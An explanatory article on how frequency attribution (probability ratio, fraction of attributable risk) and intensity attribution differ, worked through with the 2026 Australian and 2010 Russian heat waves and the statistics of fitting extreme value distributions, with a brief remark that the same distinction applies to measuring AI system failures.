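# Frequency attribution and intensity attribution of extreme events, from heat waves to AI failures

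## The two ways to measure a cause's effect on an extreme event

Frequency attribution and intensity attribution both measure how much a cause contributes to an extreme event, such as a heat wave, a flood or a serious failure of an AI system. Frequency attribution measures how much the cause changes how often events at least as extreme occur. Intensity attribution measures how much the cause changes how extreme an equally rare event is. Climate scientists developed both measures for weather, in a field called extreme event attribution, which is also the source of most of the vocabulary.

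In January 2026, a heat wave in south-eastern Australia pushed temperatures above 40°C in Melbourne and Sydney, with the hottest three days from 7 to 9 January. World Weather Attribution's *Climate change eclipses La Niña cooling in Australia to drive extreme heatwave* (2026), a rapid analysis by an international group of scientists, found that heat like this is about 5 times more likely now than in a preindustrial climate, and that climate change made it about 1.6°C hotter. 21st Century Weather's *Climate change made Australian heatwave five times more likely* (2026), a summary from an Australian research centre, lists the first result under "Frequency" and the second under "Intensity". Both results describe the same heat and the same 1.3°C of global warming, but a fivefold increase in likelihood sounds like a much bigger change than an extra 1.6°C on a day above 40°C.

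The same choice arises for AI failures, because a new model or training method can change both how often a system misbehaves and how much harm the misbehaviour does. Frequency and harm don't necessarily change together, so a developer who reports only one may leave out the one that matters.

### Two worlds and a threshold

Both measures compare a factual world, which contains the cause under study, with a counterfactual world, which is the same world without it. *Quantifying the effect of interannual ocean variability* (Risser, Stone and colleagues, 2016) calls these the "world as it is" and the "world as it may have been". The second world can't be observed, so researchers have to simulate it. Risser and colleagues ran a model of the atmosphere and land under two sets of conditions. For the first, they used the observed greenhouse gases, aerosols and sea surface temperatures. For the second,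 they returned the human contribution to the atmosphere's chemistry to its 1855 values and cooled the oceans by an estimate of the warming that people have caused. They ran each version between 50 and 400 times for every year, changing only the starting conditions, and counted how often an extreme month occurred.

An easier substitute for the world without emissions is the climate of an earlier period. Philip, Kew and colleagues (2020), in *A protocol for probabilistic extreme event attribution analyses*, which sets out World Weather Attribution's method, allow the late 19th century to be used this way. This works to the extent that nothing else important to the event has changed since then.

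Researchers also have to define which events count. No heat wave repeats exactly, so they pick a single variable, such as maximum temperature, rainfall over a set number of days, or river flow, and an event threshold, usually the value that the real event reached. Every event at or above the threshold counts. The exceedance probability is the chance of such an event in a given year. The Royal Statistical Society's *Climate change attribution of extreme events and trends* gives an example from Heathrow airport in London, where the estimated chance that the hottest day of the year exceeds 35°C rose from 4.5% in 1975 to 41.5% in 2025.

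The return period is one divided by the exceedance probability. At Heathrow, the return period of 35°C fell from about 22 years to about two and a half. Tandon (2024), in *Q&A*, an explainer on the website Carbon Brief, cites a return period of 1,000 years in today's climate for the heat of 19 July 2022, when Britain passed 40°C for the first time. That is a yearly chance of 0.1%.

A return period is the average time between events, and the actual gaps vary. An event with a return period of 5 years has a 20% chance of occurring each year, so if the years are independent, about one in three five-year periods will have no such event (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33).

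The return level for a given return period is the magnitude that events reach or exceed, on average, once in that time. In the Heathrow climate of 1975, the 22-year return level was 35°C.

### Probability ratio, fraction of attributable risk and intensity change

Let p₁ be the exceedance probability in the factual world and p₀ the exceedance probability in the counterfactual world, with the same event threshold in both. The probability ratio is

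PR = p₁ / p₀.

According to 21st Century Weather, three-day heat like that of January 2026 now comes about once every 5 years instead of once every 25. So p₁ is 20%, p₀ is 4%, and PR is 5. World Weather Attribution thinks 5 is probably too low, since climate models show a smaller change than the observations do. Many authors call this ratio the "risk ratio". Philip and colleagues prefer "probability ratio" because they reserve "risk" for the harm an event may do, which also depends on who is exposed and how well prepared they are.

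A PR of 1 means that the cause makes no difference, and a PR below 1 means that it makes the event rarer. The Australian summer, for example, followed a weak La Niña, the cool phase of a natural cycle in the Pacific Ocean. World Weather Attribution estimates that La Niña made such temperatures 20 to 45% less likely, a PR of 0.55 to 0.8, and lowered them by 0.3 to 0.5°C. Both measures work for any cause, not just greenhouse gases, as long as one can estimate what would happen without it.

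The second measure is the fraction of attributable risk, the share of the present exceedance probability that is due to the cause:

FAR = 1 − 1/PR.

If PR is 3, FAR is 0.67. For the Australian heat wave it is 0.8. FAR carries exactly the same information as PR, but the scale is very different:

| PR | FAR |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.99 |

Every PR above 10 corresponds to a FAR between 0.9 and 1. The National Academies' *Attribution of Extreme Weather Events in the Context of Climate Change* (2016), a review by the main scientific advisory body in the United States, lists this among the weaknesses of FAR, because for events that were almost impossible without the cause, FAR is close to 1 whether the effect is large or enormous. When a cause makes an event rarer, FAR is negative and can no longer be interpreted as a share of the risk.

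The FARs of different causes need not add up to 1, so a FAR of 0.8 for climate change does not limit the FARs of other causes to a total of 0.2. Suppose a flood is very unlikely unless the climate has warmed and the Pacific is in a particular state. Removing either condition would eliminate almost all of the flood's probability, so each has a FAR close to 1.

Intensity change, the third measure, does not use a fixed threshold. It holds the return period fixed and subtracts one return level from the other:

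ΔI = factual return level − counterfactual return level.

Intensity attribution measures the effect in the units of the event, such as degrees for heat. In Australia, heat with a return period of about 5 years is now about 1.6°C hotter than it would have been without human-caused warming. For rain, a percentage is often more convenient. *How do scientists know if climate change made a heat wave*, by Smiley, Singh and colleagues, reports that climate change increased the rainfall of Hurricane Harvey, which flooded parts of Houston in 2017, by roughly 20 to 38%.

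### Both measures on one plot

A single plot can show all of this. The horizontal axis is the return period, with rarer events further to the right, and the vertical axis is the magnitude. The factual and counterfactual worlds each have a curve, which rises to the right because rarer events are more extreme. For heat in a warming climate, the factual curve lies above the counterfactual one.

A horizontal line at the event threshold meets the factual curve at one return period and the counterfactual curve further to the right, at a longer one. The horizontal gap between the curves is the frequency attribution, and PR is the longer return period divided by the shorter. The return period axis is normally logarithmic, so equal distances stand for equal ratios and the width of the gap shows PR directly. The intensity attribution, ΔI, is the vertical distance between the curves at a given return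 period.

The Australian figures fix three points on such a plot. The factual curve reaches the observed heat, M, at 5 years. The counterfactual curve reaches M at 25 years and is at M minus 1.6°C at 5 years. Without any warming, a one-in-25-year heat wave would therefore have been only about 1.6°C hotter than a one-in-5-year heat wave. This difference is approximate because the published figures are rounded and combine several lines of evidence. Because the curve climbs slowly, a small shift upwards moves it a long way sideways, so warming can make a heat wave five times as frequent while making it only 1.6°C hotter.

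The National Academies print a plot of this kind for July heat waves in western Russia, with one curve for simulations of the 1960s and one for the 2000s. Two groups of scientists came to seemingly opposite conclusions about the heat wave of July 2010. At that heat wave's magnitude, the return period drops from 99 years to 33, which gives a PR of 3 and a FAR of 0.67. The vertical gap between the curves is small compared with how far that July's temperature was above the July average.

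Philip and colleagues note that the two measures correspond to each other as long as the probability falls with increasing magnitude, which it nearly always does. The measures then agree on the direction of the effect at any one place on the plot, because if the factual curve is above the counterfactual one there, it is also to the left of it. But the two curves can cross, and then a cause may make moderate events rarer and the most extreme ones more common, so the direction of the effect depends on which threshold or return period one picks.

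### A class of events, not the single event

PR and FAR describe the class of events at least as extreme as the one observed. As the National Academies explain it, a FAR of 0.8 means that four out of five such events in the factual world would not have happened in the counterfactual one. It does not identify which four, so the heat wave of January 2026 may have been one that would have happened anyway. Reading a FAR of 0.8 to mean that climate change supplied 80% of the heat is a natural but serious mistake.

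The National Academies cite work by Hannart and colleagues that goes further, in which FAR is interpreted as an estimate of the probability that human influence was a necessary cause of the event, meaning that the event would not have occurred without it. The mathematics is sound, but the National Academies are wary of using it for weather. The probabilities in the calculation describe a broad class of events, not the particular event, and because warming affects the whole climate, it is hard to say what it would mean for one event to have escaped its influence. They think a statement about changed probabilities is usually more useful.

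Intensity attribution does not strictly avoid the problem. ΔI compares two heat waves of equal rarity, one from each world, and the weather behind them may differ. "1.6°C hotter" is therefore not strictly a measure of how much warming changed those three days in January, although 21st Century Weather's summary describes emissions as adding 1.6°C to the temperatures recorded. Finding out how much cooler those particular days would have been requires keeping the actual weather pattern and removing only the warming. This is a form of conditional attribution, which holds some circumstances of the event fixed, and it can give a different number.

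### From the Thames floods to the heat wave of 2003

The Oxford physicist Myles Allen brought the idea of attributing a share of an event's probability, rather than the event itself, into climate science with a short commentary, *Liability for climate change* (Allen, 2003). He was writing in January 2003 as the Thames rose towards his kitchen door. In the opening, which Tandon quotes, a representative of the UK's weather service has just said on the radio that global warming might make such floods more frequent, but that nobody can attribute this particular one to past emissions. Allen wondered whether such attribution was impossible in principle or only at the time.

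He got round the difficulty with FAR, which the *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, defines as 1 − P0/P1. Epidemiologists had long used the same quantity. A doctor cannot tell whether smoking caused one patient's lung cancer, but can compare how often smokers and non-smokers get the disease. According to the National Academies, Allen justified applying FAR to an individual event with a legal principle rather than a physical one, that an uninsured loss should be treated as equal to the cost of insuring against a similar loss. A fair premium rises in proportion to the probability of the loss, so whoever is responsible for three quarters of the probability would owe three quarters of the premium. Slides from the University of Oxford later applied the principle to a flood whose risk human influence has doubled. If the flood occurs, human influence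 is "to blame" for half the risk, which is not the same as half the water.

The first application soon followed. In *Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003*, Stott, Stone and Allen (2004) asked how far people had raised the chance of a summer like that of 2003, the hottest on record in central and western Europe. They measured the mean summer temperature over a large part of continental Europe and the Mediterranean, and set a threshold of 1.6°C above the 1961 to 1990 average. 2003 was the only year since 1851 to exceed it. (This 1.6°C is a threshold, not a change, and matches the Australian figure only by coincidence.) They used a climate model to estimate the chance of passing the threshold with and without human influence.

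The best estimate of FAR was 0.75, which means a PR of 4. The Encyclopedia of the Environment's *Attribution of singular weather events to climate change* gives a wide range for both, 50 to 90% for FAR and 2 to 10 for PR. Stott and colleagues cautiously concluded in their paper that human influence had very likely at least doubled the risk. Grist's *Study says human activity raises risk of heat waves; lawsuits possible*, a news item from the time, also mentions a companion article that Allen wrote with a senior British lawyer about when a court might find emitters liable.

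This first result was a frequency attribution, in which the threshold was fixed and the probability of exceeding it changed. In 2012, Friederike Otto and colleagues reexamined the 2010 Russian heat wave and considered the change in magnitude alongside the change in probability. The protocol that World Weather Attribution follows now defines both.

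## Choosing the question: the 2010 Russian heat wave

In 2010, western Russia had its hottest July since at least 1880. Wildfires polluted the air in Moscow, and the heat lasted until the middle of August. *Reconciling two approaches to attribution of the 2010 Russian heat wave* (Otto, Massey and colleagues, 2012) cites estimates of 55,000 deaths, a 25% fall in the year's crop production and more than $15 billion in economic losses. Nothing in the preceding months had suggested such heat was coming, since Moscow had had an unusually cold winter and a fairly mild spring.

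Within 15 months of the heat wave, two groups of scientists published explanations that looked incompatible. In March 2011, Dole, Hoerling and colleagues, a team led from NOAA, the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency, published *Was there a basis for anticipating the 2010 Russian heat wave?* (2011). They concluded that the event was "mainly due to natural internal atmospheric variability", which Otto and colleagues later paraphrased as "mainly natural in origin". In October, Stefan Rahmstorf and Dim Coumou of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published *Increase of extreme events in a warming world* (2011). They estimated a probability of about 80% that the July record would not have occurred without climate warming, and wrote that their results contradicted those of Dole and colleagues. In a Carbon Brief article the same week, *Monte Carlo versus blocking formations*,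 Donald (2011) described the science as apparently divided over whether climate change had caused the heat wave.

### The search for a warning sign

Dole and colleagues asked whether anyone could have anticipated the heat wave, so they looked for a factor, human or natural, that was knowable in advance and would explain its size. They measured the heat wave by the mean July temperature over a large box around Moscow, which was about 5°C above average in 2010.

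They began with the linear trend in July temperatures, which showed a total change of −0.1°C between 1880 and 2009. The last 65 Julys were on average no warmer than the 65 before them. If July had not warmed, warming could hardly have accounted for much of the 5°C.

Next, they ran two models of the atmosphere 50 times each with the sea surface temperatures, sea ice and carbon dioxide of July 2010, and another 50 times each with average conditions for 1971 to 2000. The 2010 conditions made little difference on average. A few runs did produce heat waves like the real one, but these came from random variation in the simulated atmosphere and so gave no basis for a forecast.

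The immediate cause was a "block", an area of high pressure that stays in place for weeks. It drew subtropical air north and kept the skies clear. Runs of NOAA's forecasting model started in early June showed no raised chance of a long block in July. Runs started in late June showed blocks lasting about twice as long as usual, but by then the real one had already formed.

All of these tests concern the magnitude of the heat wave or the chance of predicting it, and they provide little evidence of how the probability of such heat had changed. Dole and colleagues acknowledge that 50 runs are too few to measure changes in the extremes. They also suggest, based on a separate set of 22 climate models, that the region might be about to enter a period in which the probability rises quickly.

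### Counting records

Rahmstorf and Coumou counted record-breaking months. Rahmstorf explained the method in *On record-breaking extremes* (Stefan, 2011), a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, where he signs with his first name. If the climate doesn't change, each year in a series of n years is equally likely to be the hottest, so the last year has a 1/n chance of setting a record. In a series of about 125 years, that chance is 0.8%, and the final decade should have about 0.08 records on average.

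To find the number with warming, they drew a smooth curve through Moscow's July temperatures from 1881 to 2009 to represent the slow change in climate. They added random variation of the same size as the real variation from year to year, repeated this 100,000 times, and counted the records in the final decade. (This kind of repeated random trial is called a Monte Carlo simulation.) The average was 0.41. PIK's *The Moscow heat wave of summer 2010* gives the sum behind the 80%:

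(0.41 − 0.079) / 0.41 = 0.81.

This is a FAR, and the corresponding PR is 5.2. The event is "a new July record", which has no fixed threshold because the temperature to beat depends on the years before. A July that beats the old record by a tenth of a degree counts as much as one that beats it by three degrees. Rahmstorf and Coumou left 2010 out of the trend curve, to be cautious, and counted simulated records for 2000 to 2009, so the temperature of July 2010 did not affect the 80%.

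The "climate warming" in their conclusion is the smooth curve, whatever caused it. Stefan says the method does not do attribution in the usual sense, because temperature data alone cannot separate the effect of greenhouse gases from that of, say, the city's growth. He uses other evidence to argue that natural variability alone is very unlikely to explain the warming.

The wording of the 80% figure also makes it easy to misread a FAR as a statement about one event. Otto and colleagues suggest saying that the probability rose by a factor of five, or that 80% of the current risk is attributable to the trend. Rahmstorf seems to have changed his view on this. In his blog post of November 2011, he compared the warming to a loaded die that rolls five times as many sixes, and gave an 80% chance that any one six was due to the loading. Coumou and Rahmstorf took the safer position a few months later,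 in a passage quoted by The Register (2012). They called the question of whether a particular six was due to the loading "ill-posed" and discussed only how many sixes the die rolls.

### Had July warmed at all?

Part of the dispute was factual, so no choice of question could settle it. Dole and colleagues found no warming in July, while Rahmstorf and Coumou found a lot.

*The Moscow Warming Hole* (Stefan 2011) attributes the difference to the period chosen and to a correction in the data. Cities are warmer than the countryside, so compilers of global temperature records adjust for urban growth. In one widely used data set, the adjustment for Moscow lowered the warming since 1880 by 1.8°C in every month, although the city's extra warmth occurs mostly in winter. This turned a July warming of about 1.7°C into a slight cooling. A straight line fitted from 1880 also hides that most of the relevant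 warming came after 1980. Satellite data, which do not depend on city thermometers, show that July temperatures in a large region around Moscow rose by 1.4°C between 1979 and 2009.

The NOAA team replied within days. NOAA's *Ongoing Scientific Assessment of the 2010 Western Russia Heatwave* (2011) gives July trends for 1979 to 2009 from five data sets, all showing warming of between 0.20 and 0.49°C per decade. NOAA objected that the single station in Moscow had warmed faster than the region, and that July temperatures there vary too much to say with high confidence that the climate had changed. It still concluded that most of the event's magnitude was natural, but recognised that the two papers had asked different questions, one about the causes of the extreme magnitude and one about the changing probability of a record. It accepted that warming would make July temperatures more likely to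 pass a given threshold, and warned that the size of this increase is very sensitive to how much background warming one assumes.

Both measures depend on that warming. If July in western Russia had not warmed or become more variable, the factual and counterfactual curves would coincide, so PR would be 1 and ΔI would be zero. Reconciling the papers therefore requires establishing the warming first.

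### Otto and colleagues' analysis, step by step

Otto and colleagues did this with observations from 1950 onwards. They judged the earlier data less reliable, partly because some weather stations had moved from city centres to airports. They fitted a generalised Pareto distribution, a type of curve for rare, high values, to the hottest fifth of the values for western Russia. If the climate had been constant, July 2010 would have had a return period of about 1,000 years, with a lower 95% confidence limit of 250 years.

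They then allowed for a trend by comparing July temperatures in the region with the global mean temperature, rather than fitting a straight line through time. They found that the region had warmed 1.9 times as much as the globe, give or take 0.8, and shifted the whole distribution up to match without changing its shape. The return period of July 2010 fell to about 250 years, with a lower bound of about 90, so the trend had made such heat three to four times as likely.

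Sixty Julys provide little evidence about an event this rare. People also studied this region only after the heat wave had struck it, which creates a selection problem. The box covers less than 1% of the world's land, and Otto and colleagues point out that a one-in-250-year event could occur every few years somewhere on the globe. They therefore wanted a model to confirm the result.

The model, HadAM3P, simulates the atmosphere using observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice. Volunteers ran it on their home computers through a project called weatherathome, which allowed about 1,600 simulations of the 1960s and 1,200 of the 2000s. Nearly half of the runs for the 2000s simulate 2010, but leaving these out does not visibly change the result. The 1960s serve as the counterfactual world, though a less complete one than a world without emissions, because humans had already influenced the climate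 to some extent by then.

Since the project saved only monthly figures, Otto and colleagues could not track blocks day by day. Instead, they built a single index, in degrees, from the July temperature and the height of a pressure level in the middle of the atmosphere, which rises under a block. July 2010 was extreme on this index, but it followed the usual relation between heat and high pressure, so it looked like an amplified version of an ordinary hot July.

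The model was 3°C too warm on average in this region, and its pressure heights varied too widely. Otto and colleagues subtracted the 3°C and rescaled the results to match the spread of the observations.

When the runs are ranked from hottest to coolest July, the return period of each July temperature is the number of runs divided by its rank. In 1,600 runs, the 16th hottest July therefore has a return period of 100 years. For heat like that of 2010, this method gives return periods of 99 years in the 1960s and 33 years in the 2000s, as shown on the National Academies' plot. A July with a 33-year return period was about 1°C hotter in the 2000s than in the 1960s. The 2010 heat wave was more than 5°C above the average July of the 1960s.

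### Two thirds of the probability, a fifth of the heat

The two return periods give a PR of 3 and a FAR of 0.67, and ΔI is 1°C. To compare ΔI with the verdict of Dole and colleagues, one can divide it by the anomaly, which is the departure from the average:

1°C / 5°C = 0.2.

So the warming accounts for two thirds of the present probability of such heat, but for slightly less than a fifth of the anomaly, which was more than 5°C. In the paper's press release, AGU's *Russian heat wave had both manmade and natural causes* (2012), Otto's co-author Neil Massey calls the event "mostly natural" in magnitude and "mostly human-induced" in probability.

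Suppose the top of a sea wall is 5 metres above the old average sea level, and the sea has since risen by 1 metre. A 4-metre storm surge is now enough to reach the top, and four fifths of the water's height then comes from the storm. But if surges of at least 4 metres are three times as common as surges of at least 5 metres, two out of three of the surges that now reach the top would have fallen short without the rise.

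In western Russia, the weather had to add about 4°C in the 2000s to reach the heat of 2010, and about 5°C in the 1960s. The 4°C is most of the anomaly, and Dole and colleagues were right that a natural block can produce it. But the one-degree difference between the decades turned a one-in-99-year July into a one-in-33-year July. That degree was about a fifth of the anomaly, yet about two thirds of the Julys that reach the threshold in the climate of the 2000s would have missed it in the 1960s. These shares need not be equal, because how much a degree changes the probability depends on how variable July is and how rare the event is.

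### How well the reconciliation holds up

The fifth is the weaker of the two numbers, because it depends on the baseline from which one measures the anomaly. Otto and colleagues used the average July of the 1960s. Other baselines are just as easy to defend, and they give very different shares for the same 1°C:

| Baseline | Heat above the baseline | Share due to the 1°C of warming |
|---|---|---|
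| Average July of the 2000s | about 4°C | 0%, since the baseline already includes the warming |
| Long-term average, for the hottest day rather than the month | about 12°C | about 8% |
| Average July of the 1960s | about 5°C | about 20% |
| A one-in-33-year July of the 1960s | about 1°C | 100% |

The 12°C figure comes from AGU, and the second row assumes that warming adds as much to the hottest day as to the monthly average. The last row is included because a city that had already prepared for a one-in-33-year July might well care only about the heat beyond that. ΔI is 1°C in every row because it doesn't depend on a comparison with an average July. It is therefore better to report the 1°C than to report it as a fraction, such as one-fifth.

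With the baseline fixed at the 1960s, the conclusion that natural variability accounts for most of the heat is fairly secure. NOAA's range of trends implies roughly 0.6 to 1.5°C of warming over the three decades to 2009, or 12 to 30% of a 5°C anomaly. The conclusion also holds with the warming that Rahmstorf and Coumou took from satellite data.

The two-thirds figure is uncertain. Otto and colleagues call their results illustrative and say they did not assess the real FAR, which would require a thorough treatment of the errors. The bias correction worries them most. An error in the correction has the same effect as a wrong threshold, and because their two curves bend, PR changes with the threshold. The correction is 3°C, three times the warming they were trying to measure.

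Chance adds uncertainty because few model runs were as hot as 2010. A return period of 99 years in 1,600 runs means about 16 such runs, and 33 years in 1,200 runs means about 36. If the runs are independent, these counts give a 95% range of roughly 1.7 to 5.4 for PR and 0.4 to 0.8 for FAR. "Mostly human-induced" requires a FAR above 0.5, so the model runs alone do not quite establish it. The observations also support the claim, with a PR of three to four, which makes it more believable than either line of evidence would alone.

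However, the event is much less rare in the model than in the observations. In the model, heat like that of 2010 now has a return period of 33 years, while the observations give 250 years, with a lower bound of 90. This discrepancy is tolerable for someone who needs only the ratio, but it is too large for estimating how often such heat will return.

"Mostly" is also misleading when it describes a share of probability. Climate Change Post, a website that summarises climate research, reports on a later analysis in which warming between 1960 and 2000 roughly tripled the risk of a severe heat wave in western Russia, the dry soil of 2010 raised it sixfold, and the two together raised it 13-fold. That gives FARs of 0.67 for the warming and 0.83 for the dry soil. By this measure the heat wave was mostly due to climate change and also mostly due to drought, which is possible because FARs need not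 add up to 1. By contrast, if one cause accounts for a fifth of the anomaly, everything else accounts for the other four fifths.

Otto and colleagues were right that the magnitude can be mostly natural while most of the probability comes from warming. Their claim that there was "no substantive contradiction" between the two 2011 papers is slightly overstated, because the papers disagreed about whether July had warmed.

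### Write the question down first

NOAA, in the overview of its assessment, remarks that the variety of questions about the heat wave can confuse the public and even scientists about its causes. The remedy is to write the question down before calculating anything. It should name the variable, the place and the period, say what stays fixed (a threshold or a return period), and define the world that serves as the comparison. Here is how the questions of 2011 and 2012 look in that form:

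| Study | What it measured | Comparison | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dole and colleagues | How far July 2010 was above average in western Russia | Conditions of 2010 with those of 1971 to 2000, and the trend since 1880 | Warming contributed little |
| Rahmstorf and Coumou | New July records in Moscow in a decade | Smoothed local warming with no warming | Five times as many |
| Otto and colleagues, frequency | Julys at least as hot as 2010 in western Russia | The 2000s with the 1960s | Three times as likely |
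| Otto and colleagues, intensity | A one-in-33-year July in western Russia | The 2000s with the 1960s | About 1°C hotter |

The "five times" and "three times" figures estimate different quantities because they refer to different places, events and counterfactuals.

Which question to ask depends on the decision. A planner whose hospital or railway can cope with heat up to a certain temperature has a fixed threshold, and needs frequency attribution along with the actual probabilities. Using the model's return periods, the chance of at least one July like 2010's in 30 years rises from 26% to 60%. Using the 250-year return period from the observations, the chance is only 11% today. An engineer designing a new building to withstand a one-in-33-year July has a fixed return period instead, and needs to know that this July is now 1°C hotter.

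An event can become several times as likely and still be improbable. In the abstract of *The hot summer of 2010* (2011), which NOAA reprints, Barriopedro and colleagues project that heat waves on the scale of 2003 and 2010 will become 5 to 10 times as likely within 40 years, but that a repeat of 2010 in the same region will remain fairly unlikely until the second half of the century. A group of attribution scientists also warns, in a report quoted by Donald, that planners who wrongly blame climate change for an event may spend scarce money preparing for something that is about to become rarer.

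A court that wants to know whether the heat would probably have happened anyway is asking about probability, so FAR is the natural starting point, though the caution about single events applies here as it does to any FAR. If the court instead wants to know how much worse the defendant made the heat, it needs ΔI. Massey thinks the probability can also be used to calculate what climate change cost the Russian economy that summer, though converting a FAR into money or deaths takes further assumptions.

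Neither measure would have been much use to a forecaster in June 2010. Even after the threefold increase, the chance of such heat in any one July is 3% in the model, so the best forecast would still have been that it would not happen. A forecaster needs to know whether the coming July will differ from other Julys in the same climate, and Dole and colleagues found almost no sign that this one would until the block had formed.

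## Calculating both numbers from the same data

The study of the Russian heat wave used about 2,800 simulated Julys. A weather record has only one July, or one hottest day, per year, and too few are extreme for counting to work well. Domingo, Parnell and Stephenson report in *Climate change attribution* that the temperature at Heathrow exceeded 35°C in one of the 32 years from 1960 to 1991 and in six of the 33 years from 1992 to 2024. This gives a PR of 5.8, but one more such year in the earlier period would have cut it to 2.9.

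Under the protocol of Philip and colleagues, researchers instead fit a curve to the whole series and calculate both PR and ΔI from it. The Heathrow chances of 4.5% in 1975 and 41.5% in 2025 come from such a fit and give a PR of 9.2. The calculation takes up the middle steps of the protocol's eight, which run from deciding whether to study an event to announcing the result.

### Fitting a distribution to the yearly extremes

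Researchers first choose a single number to measure the event, such as the hottest day of the year or the highest three-day rainfall, and take its largest value in each year. They then usually fit a generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution to these yearly maxima. There is a mathematical reason for this choice. If the maxima of larger and larger samples settle into a stable pattern once rescaled, that pattern has to be a GEV distribution, much as averages tend towards a normal distribution. The chance that a year's maximum stays at or below x is

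F(x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)),

and the exceedance probability is 1 − F(x).

The location, μ, sets where the distribution lies. The yearly maximum stays below μ in about 37% of years. The scale, σ, sets how widely the maxima vary, in the units of the event. The shape, ξ, sets how fast the chance of even higher values runs out, so it matters most for rare events:

- If ξ is negative, the distribution has an upper limit, σ/|ξ| above the location.
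- If ξ is zero, there is no limit, and far out in the tail each further σ divides the exceedance probability by about 2.7. This is a Gumbel distribution, and the formula becomes F(x) = exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/σ)).
- If ξ is positive, the probability falls more slowly, and the tail is "heavy".

A tail can be too heavy to be believable. A rule in *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles* (2025) implies that the variance is infinite once the shape parameter ξ reaches 0.5. Philip and colleagues penalise extreme values of ξ during the fit, which keeps it roughly between −0.4 and 0.4.

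To bring in climate change, they let the distribution depend on the global mean temperature, T, smoothed over four years to remove most of the influence of El Niño. This works better than using the calendar year, because the world has not warmed at a steady rate. For heat, the location becomes

μ = m + αT,

where m is a constant and α is the number of degrees by which the yearly maximum rises for each degree of global warming. A computer then searches for the values of m, α, σ and ξ that make the observed series most probable.

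This gives a distribution for any global temperature. The researchers evaluate it at today's temperature, T₁, and again at the temperature of the counterfactual climate, T₀, for which they often use the year 1900. The two distributions give p₁ and p₀ at the event threshold, and so PR. The change in intensity is even simpler:

ΔI = α(T₁ − T₀).

Researchers estimate the uncertainty with a method called the bootstrap. They draw years at random from the record, with replacement, to make a new series of the same length, in which some years appear more than once and others not at all. They fit the distribution again, recalculate PR and ΔI, and repeat the whole process about 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results for each number is its 95% confidence interval.

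It is hard to decide whether the fit should include the event that prompted the study. Leaving it out wastes information, but including it exaggerates the trend, because researchers chose the event for being extreme. Philip and colleagues leave it out, but require the fitted distribution to give it a probability above zero. Including or excluding the event can decide the result. *On the attribution of weather events to climate change* (2023) examines the Siberian heat wave of 2020 with 5,000 bootstrap samples, which fall into two separate groups, presumably those that contain 2020 and those that don't. The link with global temperature is statistically significant only if the fit includes 2020.

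### Heat shifts, rain scales

For heat, Philip and colleagues assume that warming shifts the whole distribution up by the same number of degrees and leaves σ and ξ unchanged, which they call a shift fit. ΔI is therefore the same for a one-in-10-year heat wave as for a one-in-1,000-year heat wave.

For rain, they multiply μ and σ by the same factor, which grows exponentially with global temperature. In this scale fit, every return level rises by the same percentage. One reason for using it is that air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming (the Clausius–Clapeyron relation), so where moisture is plentiful, a downpour should grow in proportion to its size. Another is that shifting a rainfall distribution downwards could produce negative rainfall.

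A single weather record is too short to test these assumptions, but long simulations can be used to test them. *Estimating changes in temperature extremes from millennial scale climate simulations* (2015) compares 1,000-year runs of a preindustrial and a future climate for the contiguous United States. Hot extremes largely follow the average summer temperature, as a shift fit requires. Cold extremes warm by more than the average winter temperature, partly because winters become less variable.

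The assumption does not hold everywhere, even for heat. *A spatio-temporal statistical framework for heatwave attribution under climate change* (2026) lets σ vary with global temperature in one European region and finds that it seems to fall as the world warms. A small fall in σ matters a lot for rare events. Suppose that the location rises by 1°C, σ falls from 1°C to 0.9°C, and the shape parameter is zero. A one-in-100-year event lies 4.6σ above the location, so the narrower spread offsets 0.46°C of the rise, and ΔI is 0.54°C instead of the 1°C that a shift fit would have given.

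### Why the two measures agree in sign

For any one event, the PR and ΔI read from the two curves agree in direction, as long as the exceedance probability in each climate falls as the magnitude rises.

Let x be the magnitude of the event and p₁ the probability of exceeding it in the factual climate. Let y be the magnitude that the counterfactual climate exceeds with the same probability. Then x and y are the factual and counterfactual return levels for p₁, and ΔI = x − y. If ΔI is positive, x is higher than y, so the counterfactual climate exceeds x less often than it exceeds y. Its probability of exceeding x, p₀, is therefore less than p₁, so PR is above 1. By the same reasoning, PR is below 1 if ΔI is negative and equal to 1 if ΔI is zero.

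The proof covers only the return period of the event itself, because the curves may cross elsewhere.

The proof also applies to causes that make an event rarer. Philip and colleagues describe a cold spell in Peru from June to August 2013, with a PR of 0.08 (95% range 0.02 to 0.21). If the magnitude is how cold it gets, ΔI is negative, because cold of the same rarity is now milder. The two measures therefore show change in the same direction and can seem to conflict only in size, as the two thirds and the one fifth did in Russia.

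In a shift fit, the sign of α determines whether ΔI is above or below zero and whether PR is above or below 1 in every bootstrap sample. So if the 95% interval for ΔI excludes zero, the interval for PR excludes 1. This may not hold when researchers combine several data sets, because they combine the PRs and the ΔIs separately, with different weights.

### Converting degrees into a probability ratio

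The size of PR for a given ΔI depends on the tail. The simplest case is a shifted distribution with zero shape. When an event is rare, its exceedance probability is very close to

p ≈ exp(−(x − μ)/σ).

Let μ₁ be the factual location and μ₀ the counterfactual one. Dividing the two probabilities gives

PR ≈ exp(−(x − μ₁)/σ) / exp(−(x − μ₀)/σ) = exp((μ₁ − μ₀)/σ) = exp(ΔI/σ).

The threshold x cancels out, so PR is the same for every rare event, however extreme. It depends only on the ratio of the shift to the scale. A shift of 0.7σ doubles the probability.

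Suppose a heat wave now has a return period of 100 years in a place where σ is 1°C, which puts it 4.6°C above today's location. If warming has shifted the distribution by 1°C, the same temperature was 5.6°C above the old location, where its yearly chance was 0.37%. PR is then 1% divided by 0.37%, or about 2.7. If warming has shifted the distribution by 2°C, the old chance was 0.136% and PR is about 7.4. Doubling ΔI squares PR, which is one reason the two measures can give such different impressions.

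### When the tail has an upper limit

Hot extremes usually have a negative shape, and in that case the threshold no longer cancels. Let d be the distance from the event up to the factual upper limit. The counterfactual limit is lower by ΔI, so the distance to it is only d − ΔI, and for rare events

PR ≈ [d / (d − ΔI)]^(1/|ξ|).

The closer the event is to the limit, the smaller d is and the larger PR becomes. Once ΔI is as large as d, the event is at or beyond the counterfactual limit, so p₀ is zero and PR is infinite.

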